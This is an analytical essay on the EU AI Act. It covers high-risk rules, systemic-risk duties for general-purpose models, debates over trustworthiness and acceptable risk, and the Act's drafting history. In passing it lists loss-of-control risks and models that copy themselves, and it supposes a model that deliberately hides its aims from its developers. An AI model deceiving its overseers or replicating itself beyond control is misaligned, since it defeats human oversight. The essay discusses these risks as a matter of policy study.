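Market surveillance authorities can demand documents and data about a high-risk system, order its provider to correct it, and take it off the market. Under Article 82 they can act even against a system that meets all of the Act's requirements, if it still endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. This matters because a provider could follow every step of Article 9 and still sell a system that discriminates.

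Bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as national equality bodies, have a supporting role under Article 77. They can obtain documentation about the high-risk uses in Annex III and ask the market surveillance authority to organise technical tests. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows that, after the Omnibus, they now request the documentation from the market surveillance authority, which must provide it and, if necessary, obtain it from the company. Equality bodies therefore don't have to find the right company themselves, but they depend on another authority.

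The people affected also have a few rights. A deployer that uses an Annex III system to make or help make decisions about people must tell them so. Article 86 entitles a person to an explanation if a decision based on the system's output has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they think it has harmed their health, safety or rights. The deployer must explain what role the system played and the main elements of the decision.

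Article 85 also lets anyone complain to a market surveillance authority. The authority must take the complaint into account in its work, but the article doesn't oblige it to investigate each case or give the complainant a decision. The Act doesn't provide for compensation either, so a rejected applicant who wants damages has to rely on other law, such as the rules against discrimination at work. An explanation under Article 86 might give her useful evidence for such a claim.

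### The definition of systemic risk

A general-purpose model doesn't fit easily into this scheme, because it has no single use. The same model may write poems, sort job applications and search for security holes in software. Legislators therefore tied systemic risk to a model's capabilities.

Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale "across the value chain", from the model to the products that other companies build on it.

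The first model that could guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen would fairly clearly meet these conditions. A small model that marks down women's job applications would not meet them, even if it harmed thousands of applicants, because much simpler software can do the same and so the risk is not specific to advanced capabilities.

It is harder to say whether the Act's definition of systemic risk covers bias in the most advanced model when hundreds of companies build hiring tools on it. The bias harms a fundamental right, and the harm spreads through the value chain. It is arguably also specific to advanced capabilities, because employers trust the model with hiring decisions only because it is so capable. But bias could also be seen as an older problem that isn't specific to advanced models. The wording allows both readings, and people who drafted and commented on the Code of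 Practice later disagreed about it.

Fundamental rights are therefore part of the legal definition of systemic risk, but a violation of rights is not enough on its own.

### Which models count

A model falls into the systemic-risk tier if tests show that it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single calculations such as a multiplication), so classification doesn't have to wait for tests. The Commission can change this threshold as technology develops.

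The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. *Recital 112*, in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the Act, explains that training takes considerable planning and that companies allocate computing power in advance, so they can usually tell beforehand that a model will reach the threshold. A provider may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, but it has to convince the Commission.

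Annex XIII lists the criteria the Commission considers when it designates a model that has not triggered the presumption: the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), the data, the computing power, the kinds of input and output, test results, reach in the EU market and the number of users. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU have access to it. Capability tests may take into account how autonomously the model acts and which tools it can use.

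None of the annex's criteria concerns how often a model discriminates or reveals personal data. The Commission could designate a biased model because many businesses use it, but the annex doesn't list bias as a reason. This fits the statement in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111* that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities". So although harm to fundamental rights counts as systemic, it plays almost no part in deciding which models the rules cover.

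### What providers of these models must do

All providers of general-purpose models must document them, give technical information to companies that build on them, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. There are some exceptions for open-source models, but not for those with systemic risk. Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk:

- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
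- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level;
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office;
- protect the model and the machines it runs on from attack.

The provider's risk assessment covers risks from the model's development, sale and use. Companies and authorities that use the model have no obligation equivalent to the one in Article 27.

The Commission has exclusive power to enforce these duties and does so through the AI Office. The Office can demand information and test a model or appoint experts to test it. The Commission can request changes to a model and have it restricted or withdrawn from the market. A scientific panel of independent experts can alert the Office to a dangerous model. Fines go up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum for a banned use under Article 5 is higher, at 7% or €35 million, so the Act's fines don't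 put systemic risk above fundamental rights.

### Recital 110

The recital that explains systemic risk is the passage where legislators put the two camps' concerns closest together. The European Commission's *Recital 110* page gives the full text. It starts with broad effects, such as major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. Then it lists risks that "international approaches" have identified:

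- deliberate misuse, and unintended problems of control when a model doesn't do what humans intend;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks;
- offensive cyber capabilities;
- models that use tools to control physical systems or interfere with infrastructure;
- models that copy themselves or train other models;
- harmful bias and discrimination;
- disinformation and violations of privacy that threaten democracy and human rights;
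- an event that sets off a chain reaction affecting a whole city, community or field of activity.

Both the ethics and safety camps could find their main worry in this list. The expert group had moved loss of control to a footnote in 2019, but it is now in the preamble of the AI Act. The list also includes bias, with risks to "individuals" as well as to communities and societies, although it is difficult to see how a risk to one individual could meet the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65).

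Legislators could include everything because the recital doesn't rank the risks or require anyone to address each of them. A summary has to leave some out. In a copy from December 2024, the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) lists biological and chemical weapons, loss of control, and discrimination or disinformation at scale as examples. An undated version lists only weapons and loss of control. It isn't clear which version is older, and somebody may simply have wanted a shorter sentence. Both cite recital 110, but a rights organisation would find its concerns only in the December 2024 copy.

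### A hiring tool in a city and a private firm

Suppose that a laboratory trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. The Act has no formula for estimating the computing power, but engineers commonly multiply the number of parameters by the number of tokens and then by six. For each token, a parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction, and in about four more when the training software works out how to adjust the model. The result is:

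6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations

This is 3.6 times the threshold, so the law presumes the model has high-impact capabilities. With the same data, a model would cross the threshold at about 111 billion parameters. The formula assumes the model uses all its parameters for every token, but many large models use only some of them. If this model used only 40 billion per token, training would take about 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations and the presumption would not apply. The Commission could still decide on other grounds that the model belonged in the tier.

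A software company now builds a tool on the model that ranks job applicants, and sells it to a city and to a private chain of shops. Ranking applicants is a high-risk use under Annex III, and because the tool profiles people, the software company can't claim an exemption. Once the high-risk rules apply, in December 2027, the duties fall as follows:

| Who | Main duties | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|
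| Laboratory | Notify the Commission, document and test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | AI Office |
| Software company | Manage risks to applicants, check data for bias, document and register the tool | National market surveillance authority |
| City | Use the tool as instructed, oversee it, inform applicants, register its use, assess the impact on fundamental rights | National market surveillance authority |
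| Chain of shops | Use the tool as instructed, oversee it, inform applicants | National market surveillance authority |

A laboratory's duties stay the same when a software company builds its model into a product, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 114*. The laboratory must also give that company enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do, and the two must agree in writing on the technical help the software company needs to comply.

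Suppose the hiring tool wrongly rejects two women, one who applied to the city and one who applied to the shop chain. Both can ask the employer for an explanation and complain to the national authority, but only the city had to consider beforehand how the tool might harm applicants. This difference doesn't depend on how serious the harm is, since being turned down for a job at a shop may be just as bad as being turned down for one at the town hall.

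If the national authority suspects that the bias comes from the underlying model and can't get the information it needs, it can ask the AI Office, which must supply within 30 days whatever the Office considers relevant. The authority can then make the software company fix or withdraw the tool. It cannot order the laboratory to retrain the model, because only the Commission enforces the rules on models, but it can ask the Commission to use its powers. Whether the Commission could treat the bias as a systemic risk would depend on how it read the definition.

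The allocation changes if the companies organise themselves differently. If the laboratory had built the hiring tool itself, the AI Office would supervise it as the provider of both the model and the tool, while the city and the chain would stay under the national authority. If the chain had instead taken an ordinary chatbot and set it up to rank applicants, the chain would become the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties that the software company had before. The chatbot's supplier would normally have to help, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn the chatbot into a high-risk system.

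### Where the two sets of rules meet

The example shows that information passes between the two sets of rules more easily than responsibility does. Model providers must document how they detect bias in their training data, and companies that build on the model can use information from the provider to protect applicants. The Act's definition of a "serious incident" includes deaths, damage to infrastructure and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. But the definition is written for AI systems, and the Act doesn't explain how providers should apply it to models.

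The Act largely separates the protection of fundamental rights from the regulation of systemic risk. An authority that finds discrimination in a high-risk system can act on behalf of a handful of people, whereas the AI Office must show a systemic risk at EU level before it can require a laboratory to reduce one. Anyone can complain about a high-risk system, but only companies that build on a model have the corresponding right to complain about it to the AI Office. Article 77 also gives equality bodies no direct way to request a laboratory's assessment of systemic risks. A person who believes that a model is harming people across Europe would have to persuade such a company, a national authority or the scientific panel to take up the case.

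As written, the Act looks more like what Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call compartmentalized coexistence than critical bridging. Legislators gave fundamental rights and systemic risk separate rules and supervisors, and mostly avoided deciding what happens when the two compete. That may have been sensible, because a city that buys a hiring tool can't test whether a model can help make weapons, and an AI laboratory can't foresee how every employer will use its product.

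The exception is the AI Office, which the Omnibus gave a larger role in protecting fundamental rights. The Office now has exclusive authority over most AI systems built on a general-purpose model by the model's developer or another company in the same group, and over AI in very large online platforms and search engines. It can impose fines and act on complaints from the public about these systems. It also writes the template that deployers use for their fundamental rights impact assessments. In the recitals of the Omnibus, the European Union calls on the Commission to give the Office enough permanent staff and money.

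If a national authority suspects that a laboratory's own hiring tool discriminates, it can ask the AI Office to step in. The Office has up to four months to decide whether to use its powers, and it may decline if it gives reasons. The office that decides which advanced models to test may therefore also have to decide whether to investigate a hiring tool for discrimination.

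## Legal and philosophical arguments over joining rights to risk

The AI Act mostly keeps fundamental rights and systemic risk in separate chapters, but legislators described both in terms of risk and grouped both under the word "trustworthy". Philosophers and lawyers have objected to that word, to the idea of an acceptable risk to rights, and to "systemic risk" as a legal category. Some wrote about drafts of the Act, so parts of their criticism concern wording that legislators later changed.

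### Trust in machines

In an op-ed that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre excerpted, Metzinger called trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" because only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. He argued that if an untrustworthy corporation or government acquires good, robust AI, the technology will just make its unethical behaviour more effective.

This rests on a distinction between trust and reliance, which *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'* (Freiman, 2022) traces to philosophers such as Annette Baier. Others can betray a person who trusts them, but a person who merely relies on something can only be disappointed. A lift that stops at the wrong floor may annoy someone who relies on it, but it doesn't wrong her the way a colleague would by promising to keep her secret and then telling the whole office.

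*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) applied the distinction to the expert group's guidelines, using three accounts of trust. The affective account requires the trusted party to act out of goodwill, and the normative account requires it to be able to take responsibility for its actions. AI systems can do neither. They satisfy the rational account, on which trust is a calculation that someone or something will perform well, but Ryan argues that this is only reliance. Freiman thinks the word matters in practice, because people who call a system trustworthy may start to hold the system responsible for harm that only its makers and users can answer for.

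One reply is that people who trust a technology really trust the humans behind it. Someone who trusts a bridge, for example, trusts the engineers who built it and the people who maintain it. Anyone who makes this reply can keep "trustworthy AI" as shorthand, but has to accept Metzinger's main point that only humans can be trustworthy.

Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, reject his premise. They argue that being trustworthy means being disposed to meet one's obligations, and that anything with a function has obligations of a sort. A heart should pump blood, and a satnav should find an accurate route. They explain betrayal with an example from the philosopher Katherine Hawley. If John brings extra sandwiches to work every day, his colleagues can predict that he will bring some tomorrow, but he doesn't owe them any. Trust depends on what someone ought to do, not on what he will probably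 do, and Kelp and Simion think people can have such expectations of a machine because of its function.

Kelp and Simion's critics replied with the example of YouTube's recommender system, which might perfectly fulfil its function of keeping people watching by promoting conspiracy theories. Kelp and Simion answer that the system would be trustworthy at keeping people watching, but not at preventing conspiracy theories or doing the morally right thing. This answer is consistent, but it limits the account's usefulness to the EU, because somebody still has to decide that respect for rights is part of an AI system's function.

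*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) comes closer to what the EU needs. Ferrario starts from Hawley's view that trusting someone means believing she has a commitment and relying on her to meet it. An AI system's commitments are the documented requirements for its intended use, such as accuracy, safeguards against bias and explanations of its output. The AI Act makes many of these compulsory for high-risk systems. An inspector can then check, for example, whether a hospital's triage software still meets them after a series of updates.

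The simplest reply is that trustworthiness in the Act is a legal concept. Urquhart, McGarry and Crabtree (2022), in *Legal Provocations for HCI*, describe it as the management of risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, informed by the ethical concept but distinct from it. Lawyers often give ordinary words technical meanings, as when they call a company a person without implying that it is a human being.

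Metzinger is probably right about the ordinary meaning of trust and most existing systems, but his objection matters little for the Act. Its duties already fall on people and organisations, and they would be the same if legislators had written "reliable and lawful AI" throughout. The objection was stronger against the 2019 guidelines, which were not binding. It may weaken further as AI changes, because a model that deliberately hid its aims from its developers, as the safety camp fears, would come much closer to betraying them than a faulty lift does.

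### Acceptable risk

If trustworthiness just means managed risk, someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, argue that the Commission's 2021 proposal conflated the trustworthiness of a system with the acceptability of its risks. The Commission proposed to ban uses with "unacceptable" risks and to make providers of high-risk systems reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. The final Act keeps both rules.

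Laux and colleagues object that the acceptability of a risk is a moral judgement, and that the proposal left this judgement mostly to developers, who want to sell their systems. Experts and citizens may disagree about which risks are worth taking. They also argue that trustworthiness requires continued checks and accountability after a system goes on sale, and that it depends on the institution using the software as well as on the software itself. For example, a benefits office could buy a tool that had passed every test and still use it in ways that gave claimants good reason to distrust the office.

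The Commission also wanted the law to make people trust AI, so that they would use it more. Laux and colleagues reviewed 71 papers on trust and AI in the public sector and found little reason to expect this to work. None of the 33 empirical papers studied EU citizens. In one experiment, US residents trusted human judges more than algorithmic ones and were less willing to take a case to a court that used an algorithm. Other studies found that people trusted a system more if a human took part in the decision. Laux and colleagues point out that a developer could exploit this by adding a human overseer who has hardly any effect on the outcome, which would increase people's trust in the system without making it more trustworthy.

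Their argument covers only public institutions, and deciding what is acceptable is less of a one-off decision than they suggest. Ferrario emphasises that the Act requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after sale and to have them reassessed after a substantial modification. The provider still makes most of the judgements.

The best reply is that no useful product is free of risk, so any regulator needs a rule for when a manufacturer may stop reducing it. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, argue for a reasonableness standard drawn partly from negligence law. A provider would weigh the costs and benefits of a further precaution and give reasons for its decision. The Commission had proposed what sounds like a stricter standard, that providers reduce risks "as far as possible".

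Fraser and Bello y Villarino describe how the Commission insisted on the same words for medical devices. In 2010 it objected to an international standard that let manufacturers take cost into account. The European version then required them to reduce all risks as far as possible, regardless of cost. The bodies that certify devices complained that it was unclear when a manufacturer could stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised their clients to put the economic analysis in a separate document. These manufacturers presumably kept weighing cost against safety, but in documents that inspectors were less likely to see.

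Parliament's June 2023 amendments introduced reasonableness and cost-benefit analysis. The final Article 9 covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce, but the provider must reduce those as far as "technically feasible", a phrase that leaves out cost. The old problem with medical devices could therefore return.

The two pairs of arguments conflict less than they seem to. Like Laux and colleagues, Fraser and Bello y Villarino think that judgements of acceptable risk depend on values, and they want detailed guidance from regulators and a meaningful say for the people affected. They defend a better test of acceptable risk, while Laux and colleagues mostly object to who applies the test.

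*How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* describes the CE marking, the label for products that meet EU rules, as a shortcut for people who can't examine a system themselves, with human regulators overseeing the process. The marking's reliability depends on the checks behind it, and many providers of high-risk systems are allowed to certify their own products. When an outside body certifies a system, the provider pays it and, under the 2021 proposal, could also choose it. Laux and colleagues therefore worry that certifiers will be lenient to win repeat business.

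### Rights and trade-offs

Weighing rights against benefits may be wrong in principle, even when a provider does it reasonably and honestly. In *The European Union's AI Settlement*, Gauci, a practising lawyer in Malta, argues that the Act uses the language of rights for what is really risk management. Gauci builds on work by the legal scholars Yiyang Mei and Matthew Sag, and identifies the residual risk that providers may accept as an idea from product safety. A risk manager accepts some harm if it is small enough, but a right is supposed to protect a person even when ignoring it would make most other people better off.

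**A hypothetical example.** Suppose that 100,000 people apply for jobs through an online platform, and that 10,000 of them belong to an ethnic minority. The platform can use one of two filters, and both wrongly reject some suitable applicants:

| Wrong rejections | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Minority (10,000 applicants) | 200 (2%) | 1,000 (10%) |
| Everyone else (90,000 applicants) | 1,800 (2%) | 500 (about 0.6%) |
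| Total | 2,000 | 1,500 |

Compared with filter A, filter B wrongly rejects 800 more people in the minority and 1,300 fewer outside it. It wrongly rejects a tenth of the minority, 18 times the rate for everyone else. Anyone who counted only total harm would still choose filter B, because it makes 500 fewer mistakes overall.

A rights lawyer would say the totals measure the wrong thing. EU law does not give people a general right to an accurate assessment by an employer, so filter A's 2,000 mistakes may not violate anyone's rights. Filter B may well involve indirect discrimination, which occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage without sufficient justification.

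A risk manager could respond by giving more weight to harm that falls on the minority. If a wrong rejection of a minority applicant counts *w* times as much as any other, the filters are equally bad when:

200*w* + 1,800 = 1,000*w* + 500

This gives *w* = 1.625, and filter A is better for any higher weight. But someone has to choose the weight, and a platform that preferred filter B could choose 1.5. A provider that looked only at the total would be misapplying the AI Act, which requires it to check for bias but doesn't specify a weight.

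The platform could also use filter A for the minority and filter B for everyone else. That would cause 700 mistakes, fewer than either filter alone. But the platform would be treating applicants differently because of their ethnicity, which is normally direct discrimination. It would also still be 3.6 times as likely to wrongly reject someone from the minority as someone else.

The reply to Gauci's objection is that courts routinely weigh rights. Under the EU Charter, a law may limit most rights if it respects their essence and the limit is proportionate. Judges ask whether a measure has a legitimate aim, whether it helps to achieve that aim, whether something less harmful would work as well, and whether the benefit justifies the harm. A few rights are absolute, such as human dignity, which the expert group singled out in 2019. Privacy is not absolute, and a rule that disadvantages one group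 more than others can be lawful if the justification is good enough. Gauci accepts that data protection is not absolute and cites the Court of Justice's judgment in *Pankki S* on balancing it against other values.

A similar test would apply to the platform. Reducing mistakes is a legitimate aim, and filter B serves it. Filter A is less harmful to the minority but doesn't achieve the aim as well, so the case would probably depend on the last question, whether 500 fewer mistakes overall justify five times as many wrong rejections in the minority. A court could easily decide that they don't, but it would have to weigh one harm against another to reach that decision.

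The objection fails as a claim that nobody may ever trade a right against something else, but it is stronger as a complaint about procedure. In court, whoever interferes with a right must justify it to an independent judge, and the person affected can argue back. Under Article 9, the provider decides how to weigh the right, usually in private, and may never meet the people it affects.

Gauci's comparisons with other EU laws support this version. Under data protection law, an organisation whose plans remain highly risky after safeguards must consult the supervisory authority before going ahead. Environmental law requires an assessment, with public participation, before a project gets consent. Under the AI Act, a deployer must complete a fundamental rights impact assessment in some cases but doesn't need anyone to approve it. Gauci finds the Act closer to the rules on money laundering, under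 which banks assess their own risks, keep records and report suspicious activity. That comparison is a little harsh, given the Act's bans and the authorities' power to withdraw harmful systems. But authorities usually withdraw a system after people have started using it, and perhaps after the platform has already rejected many applicants.

### Systemic risk as an open category

When the risk is discrimination in hiring, it is at least clear what is being weighed. Carey argues that "systemic risk", by contrast, is so open-ended that companies and regulators can't tell what they are supposed to prevent. Legislators wanted legal certainty, but Carey thinks they made uncertainty a permanent part of the law.

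Part of the problem is that the definition is circular. It compares a model with the most advanced ones, so the standard moves whenever a company releases a better model. The threshold for computing power used in training is a clear number, but Carey objects that it doesn't identify any particular danger, and that danger need not rise with computing power. Developers can also make a model more capable without more training, by letting it compute for longer when it answers.

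Carey uses EU fishing rules to show how hard it is to write unsettled science into law. The EU regulated the mesh size of fishing nets so that small fish could escape and stocks would recover. Experts later questioned the policy because removing the large fish depleted the genetic stock most likely to produce large fish. Scientists know far more about fish than anyone yet knows about the social effects of general-purpose models.

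When a law is this open, others must fill in the details. Carey expects the companies that develop the models to have a large say, since they have the expertise, and to favour risks they can measure. A laboratory can count how often its model gives useful answers to questions about pathogens, but would find it much harder to quantify damage to democracy or to people's dignity. If Carey is right, fundamental rights could drop out of the assessment of systemic risk without anyone having argued that they matter less.

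Carey also sees a gap between the duties attached to models and those attached to the products companies build on them. A laboratory must assess its model's systemic risks, but a company that turns the model into a popular companion chatbot may have to do little more than tell users they are talking to a machine, unless the product counts as high-risk. Yet people encounter the product rather than the model itself. Carey doesn't offer an easy solution, because heavier duties on every company that adapts a model could overwhelm small firms and divide responsibility among too many companies.

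Some of this criticism is overstated. Carey writes that the threshold provides no certainty, but companies can usually tell in advance whether they will reach it. Carey also argues that the threshold misses dangers such as a smaller model inside critical infrastructure, but the high-risk rules may well cover that case, and the Commission could also designate the model as posing systemic risk. The stronger criticism is that a company can know it has to look for systemic risks without knowing which ones.

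The argument for an open category is that it can cover dangers nobody has thought of yet. Carey himself makes much of this argument. He considers regulation essential, accepts that detailed rules make it harder for regulators to adapt, and describes how legislators' fixed categories worked badly when ChatGPT arrived. If the Act had a closed list, a company that discovered a new kind of danger in its own model would have no duty to assess it.

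A sensible compromise would put a broad definition in the law and a more specific list in a document that officials can revise quickly. Companies would know where to start, and the law would still cover new dangers. But the people who wrote the list would then decide which risks every company must examine and which it may leave out, a choice that legislators had avoided.

### Rights lawyers and product-safety regulators

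Laux and colleagues and Gauci write mainly about present harms and rights, yet they criticise the high-risk rules, the part of the Act that is meant to protect rights. Their objections therefore don't fit a quarrel between ethics and safety, in which one would expect people concerned with present harms to attack the rules on systemic risk, and people concerned with catastrophe to attack the rules on rights. The high-risk rules are also older than the chapter on systemic risk, so lawyers would have had this argument even if nobody in Brussels had ever worried about losing control of AI.

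The objections to acceptable risk and to trade-offs look more like a dispute between rights lawyers and product-safety regulators. Carey notes that the Act combines these two legal traditions and builds on a framework the EU had traditionally used for product safety. A product-safety regulator uses standards, tests and certificates to decide whether a lift is safe enough to sell, while a rights lawyer asks whether someone has wronged a particular person and where she can complain. They could disagree about the two hiring filters without either raising the risk of a catastrophe.

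Even this disagreement is between ways of thinking, and not necessarily between people who met in Brussels. A conceptual argument can show that a text is incoherent, for instance because it promises to protect each individual but lets a provider average over all of them. It can't show that the text's drafters were in conflict. Negotiators who get on well may produce an incoherent law because each leaves the others' favourite phrases alone. Bitter opponents may also agree on a clear text. Most of these critics were also commenting from outside the negotiations.

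People in the safety camp don't fit neatly on either side of this debate. They have as much reason as rights lawyers to distrust a company that judges its own risks acceptable, and Häggström shared Metzinger's suspicion of industry. Product-safety methods also work best where there is a record of past failures, and no such record exists for a disaster that has never happened.

The safety camp, though, is closer to the risk manager in how it counts harm. Much of the case for worrying about an engineered pandemic is the number of people it could kill. An authority that ranked its work by the expected number of victims might rarely examine a hiring filter, while one that started with existing violations of rights might examine it first. The scholars who object to trade-offs aren't arguing against the safety camp, but their objection could divide the ethics and safety camps over which case an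 authority should take first.

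## How general-purpose models entered the AI Act, 2021 to 2023

The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them in stages over the next two and a half years. The drafts show what changed at each stage, but less often who wanted the change and why.

### The Commission and the Council, 2021 and 2022

The Commission's proposal regulated AI according to its use. To protect safety and fundamental rights, the Commission wanted to ban a few uses, regulate high-risk ones strictly and require transparency for some others. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024) reports that the Commission estimated no more than 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. Companies that supplied pre-trained models would only have to cooperate with the businesses that used them. Kutterer thinks the Commission mostly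 had narrow models in mind, trained for one task such as sorting images. With such a model, a company building a high-risk product could ask its supplier for whatever information it needed.

The first drafts on general-purpose AI came from the Council, where a different government takes over the presidency every six months and writes the compromise texts. Slovenia, which held the presidency in late 2021, proposed to exclude general-purpose systems from the Act and presented this as a clarification. The Council of the EU reported at the time that Slovenia drew on written comments from 18 member states. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) quotes the reasoning that systems for speech recognition, translation or answering questions have no "intended purpose". Under the proposal, a company could sell speech-recognition software to anyone, and the law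 would apply only when somebody built it into, say, a tool for assessing asylum seekers.

In May 2022, France reversed the earlier exclusion of general-purpose systems. The French draft, excerpted in Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022), covered general-purpose systems that might be used in high-risk ways and gave their providers some of the duties for high-risk systems. It included open-source software, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*. France said it wanted "a fair sharing of responsibilities". Without such a rule, a small firm that built a hiring tool on another company's model might have to answer for flaws it could not see or fix.

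Companies objected. *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI* (Wang, 2025), an undergraduate thesis at Peking University, is the most detailed account of their lobbying and traces the drafts alongside company papers and meeting records. In July 2022 Google told the Commission that some of the high-risk requirements would be impractical or even impossible for general-purpose systems. The US government made a similar argument in October. In November, 23 companies and research bodies, including Microsoft, asked the Czech presidency to drop the chapter.

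The Czech presidency kept it but left the Commission to decide later, in secondary legislation, how the high-risk requirements should apply to general-purpose systems. Providers could still avoid these duties by ruling out all high-risk uses in their instructions. Kutterer writes that the delay avoided a clash between governments whose views were diverging. The Council adopted this position unanimously on 6 December 2022, according to a 2023 note by its Spanish presidency titled *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*.

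OpenAI had released ChatGPT only six days earlier. Governments had already been negotiating over general-purpose AI for a year, so ChatGPT's release can't explain why the Act covered such AI at all.

### Parliament's duties for foundation models, June 2023

ChatGPT had more influence on Parliament, which was still working on its position. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, write that its popularity surprised EU legislators. Wang reports that early in 2023, leading members of Parliament proposed treating systems that generate text without human oversight as high-risk. Parliament's position of 14 June 2023 instead created duties for "foundation models", meaning models trained on broad data at scale that people can adapt to many tasks.

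Parliament wanted providers of these models to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. Providers would have to involve independent experts and document any risks they could not remove. Developers of generative models would also have to disclose that content was AI-generated, design their models not to produce illegal content, and summarise the copyrighted material in their training data. Kutterer adds that Parliament wanted all providers of AI systems and foundation models to follow general principles. The principles she lists match the seven requirements in the 2019 guidelines, except for accountability.

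Kai Zenner, an adviser to the Christian Democrat MEP Axel Voss, explained that Parliament was looking at the whole value chain. In Gstrein and colleagues' summary of his account, developers would deal with problems such as language bias early, whatever product the model ended up in. This combined the French presidency's concern for fairness with a concern for rights. Parliament's list of risks didn't mention weapons or loss of control, although "safety" could cover both.

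Parliament was also less willing than the Council to make exceptions. It deleted the exemption for providers that ruled out high-risk uses, and it refused to exempt open-source models. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in May 2023 that the company might leave Europe if it couldn't comply, the Dutch Green MEP Kim van Sparrentak replied that legislators should not let American companies blackmail them. Altman withdrew the threat within days.

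### The dispute of November 2023

A stricter tier for the most capable models emerged during the trilogues. In its note of 17 October 2023, the Spanish presidency outlined possible compromises on "very capable foundation models" and a new AI office to supervise them. It suggested that levies on these models, and on general-purpose AI used at scale, could help pay for the office's staff.

France, Germany and Italy opposed any binding rules on foundation models at a Council working party on 9 November. Ten days later they circulated a joint paper proposing "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Wang reports that they cited Europe's competitiveness and the principle that laws should not single out a technology. Bareis (2023), in *BigTech’s Efforts to Derail the AI Act*, asked how a rule could be mandatory if nobody could enforce it. He also argued that the plan would move the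 costs of compliance and liability from the biggest AI companies to thousands of small firms and public agencies.

This dispute nearly stopped the Act from passing. The three governments objected to binding duties on models whether those duties protected people from discrimination or from catastrophe, so the dispute was not between ethics and safety.

The Spanish presidency tried to keep the tier with a new draft on 28 November, in a note also titled *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). The note described the duties as "very limited" and let companies show compliance through codes of practice, which partly met the three governments' position. A footnote also allowed for model cards, short descriptions of a model, which the governments had suggested in their paper. The main difference from their position was that the draft made the duties legally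 binding.

Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December after a session that lasted 36 hours. In the ten days since the Spanish draft, they had changed the tier considerably:

| | Draft of 28 November | December deal |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power that triggers the presumption | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations |
| Harms in the definition of systemic risk | Serious effects on products, capital, services and society, including risks to national security, public policy and public health | Effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole |
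| Use by at least 10,000 businesses | Possibly enough to put a model in the tier | One of several criteria for the Commission |
| Duty to evaluate models | All general-purpose models | Only models in the tier |

The threshold is the total number of operations for the whole training run, although Kutterer and Wang both describe it as a number of operations per second. It fell from 10²⁶ in November to 10²⁵ in December, so the presumption would have covered the model behind the hypothetical hiring tool, at 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, only under the December threshold.

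Between 28 November and 7 December, negotiators added fundamental rights to the draft definition of systemic risk. Parliament is the most likely source, because it had included them in its own list of risks in June, but the drafts don't show who asked for them. At the same time, the test for entering the systemic-risk tier came to depend more on capability and less on reach. This made it less likely that a model would enter the tier because of its effect on rights, since a model of ordinary ability can spread discrimination widely if enough employers use it.

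The open-source rules show a similar mixture, with something for both open-source developers and the AI safety community. The *GPAI Compromise proposal* (2023), a draft of 6 December, exempted open-source models from most duties, but not from those of the systemic-risk tier. Mistral, a French start-up that releases open models, had lobbied on this issue. Kutterer describes the AI safety community as fundamentally opposed to open-source developers on the same issue.

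### From "high" to "systemic" risk

Within weeks of the deal, Kutterer concluded that it kept the Act's risk-based approach. She regards systemic risk as an additional category for models whose dangers aren't confined to one use. The structure resembles the Digital Services Act, under which all platforms have some duties and the largest have more. A provider's right to argue that its model poses no systemic risk resembles a procedure in the Digital Markets Act, which regulates dominant technology companies.

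She suggests three likely influences on the tier: the rush to finish, the public debate about existential risk, and the precedent of systemic risk on online platforms. The platform precedent already covered fundamental rights, so the term didn't belong to the safety camp when negotiators adopted it.

The computing threshold has a clearer link to safety research. Kutterer traces it to proposals by AI governance researchers, including a July 2023 paper on "frontier" models. That paper suggested 10²⁶ operations as one simple way to identify models that might have dangerous capabilities, and the Spanish presidency used the same figure in November. Trilogue negotiators considered thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁶.

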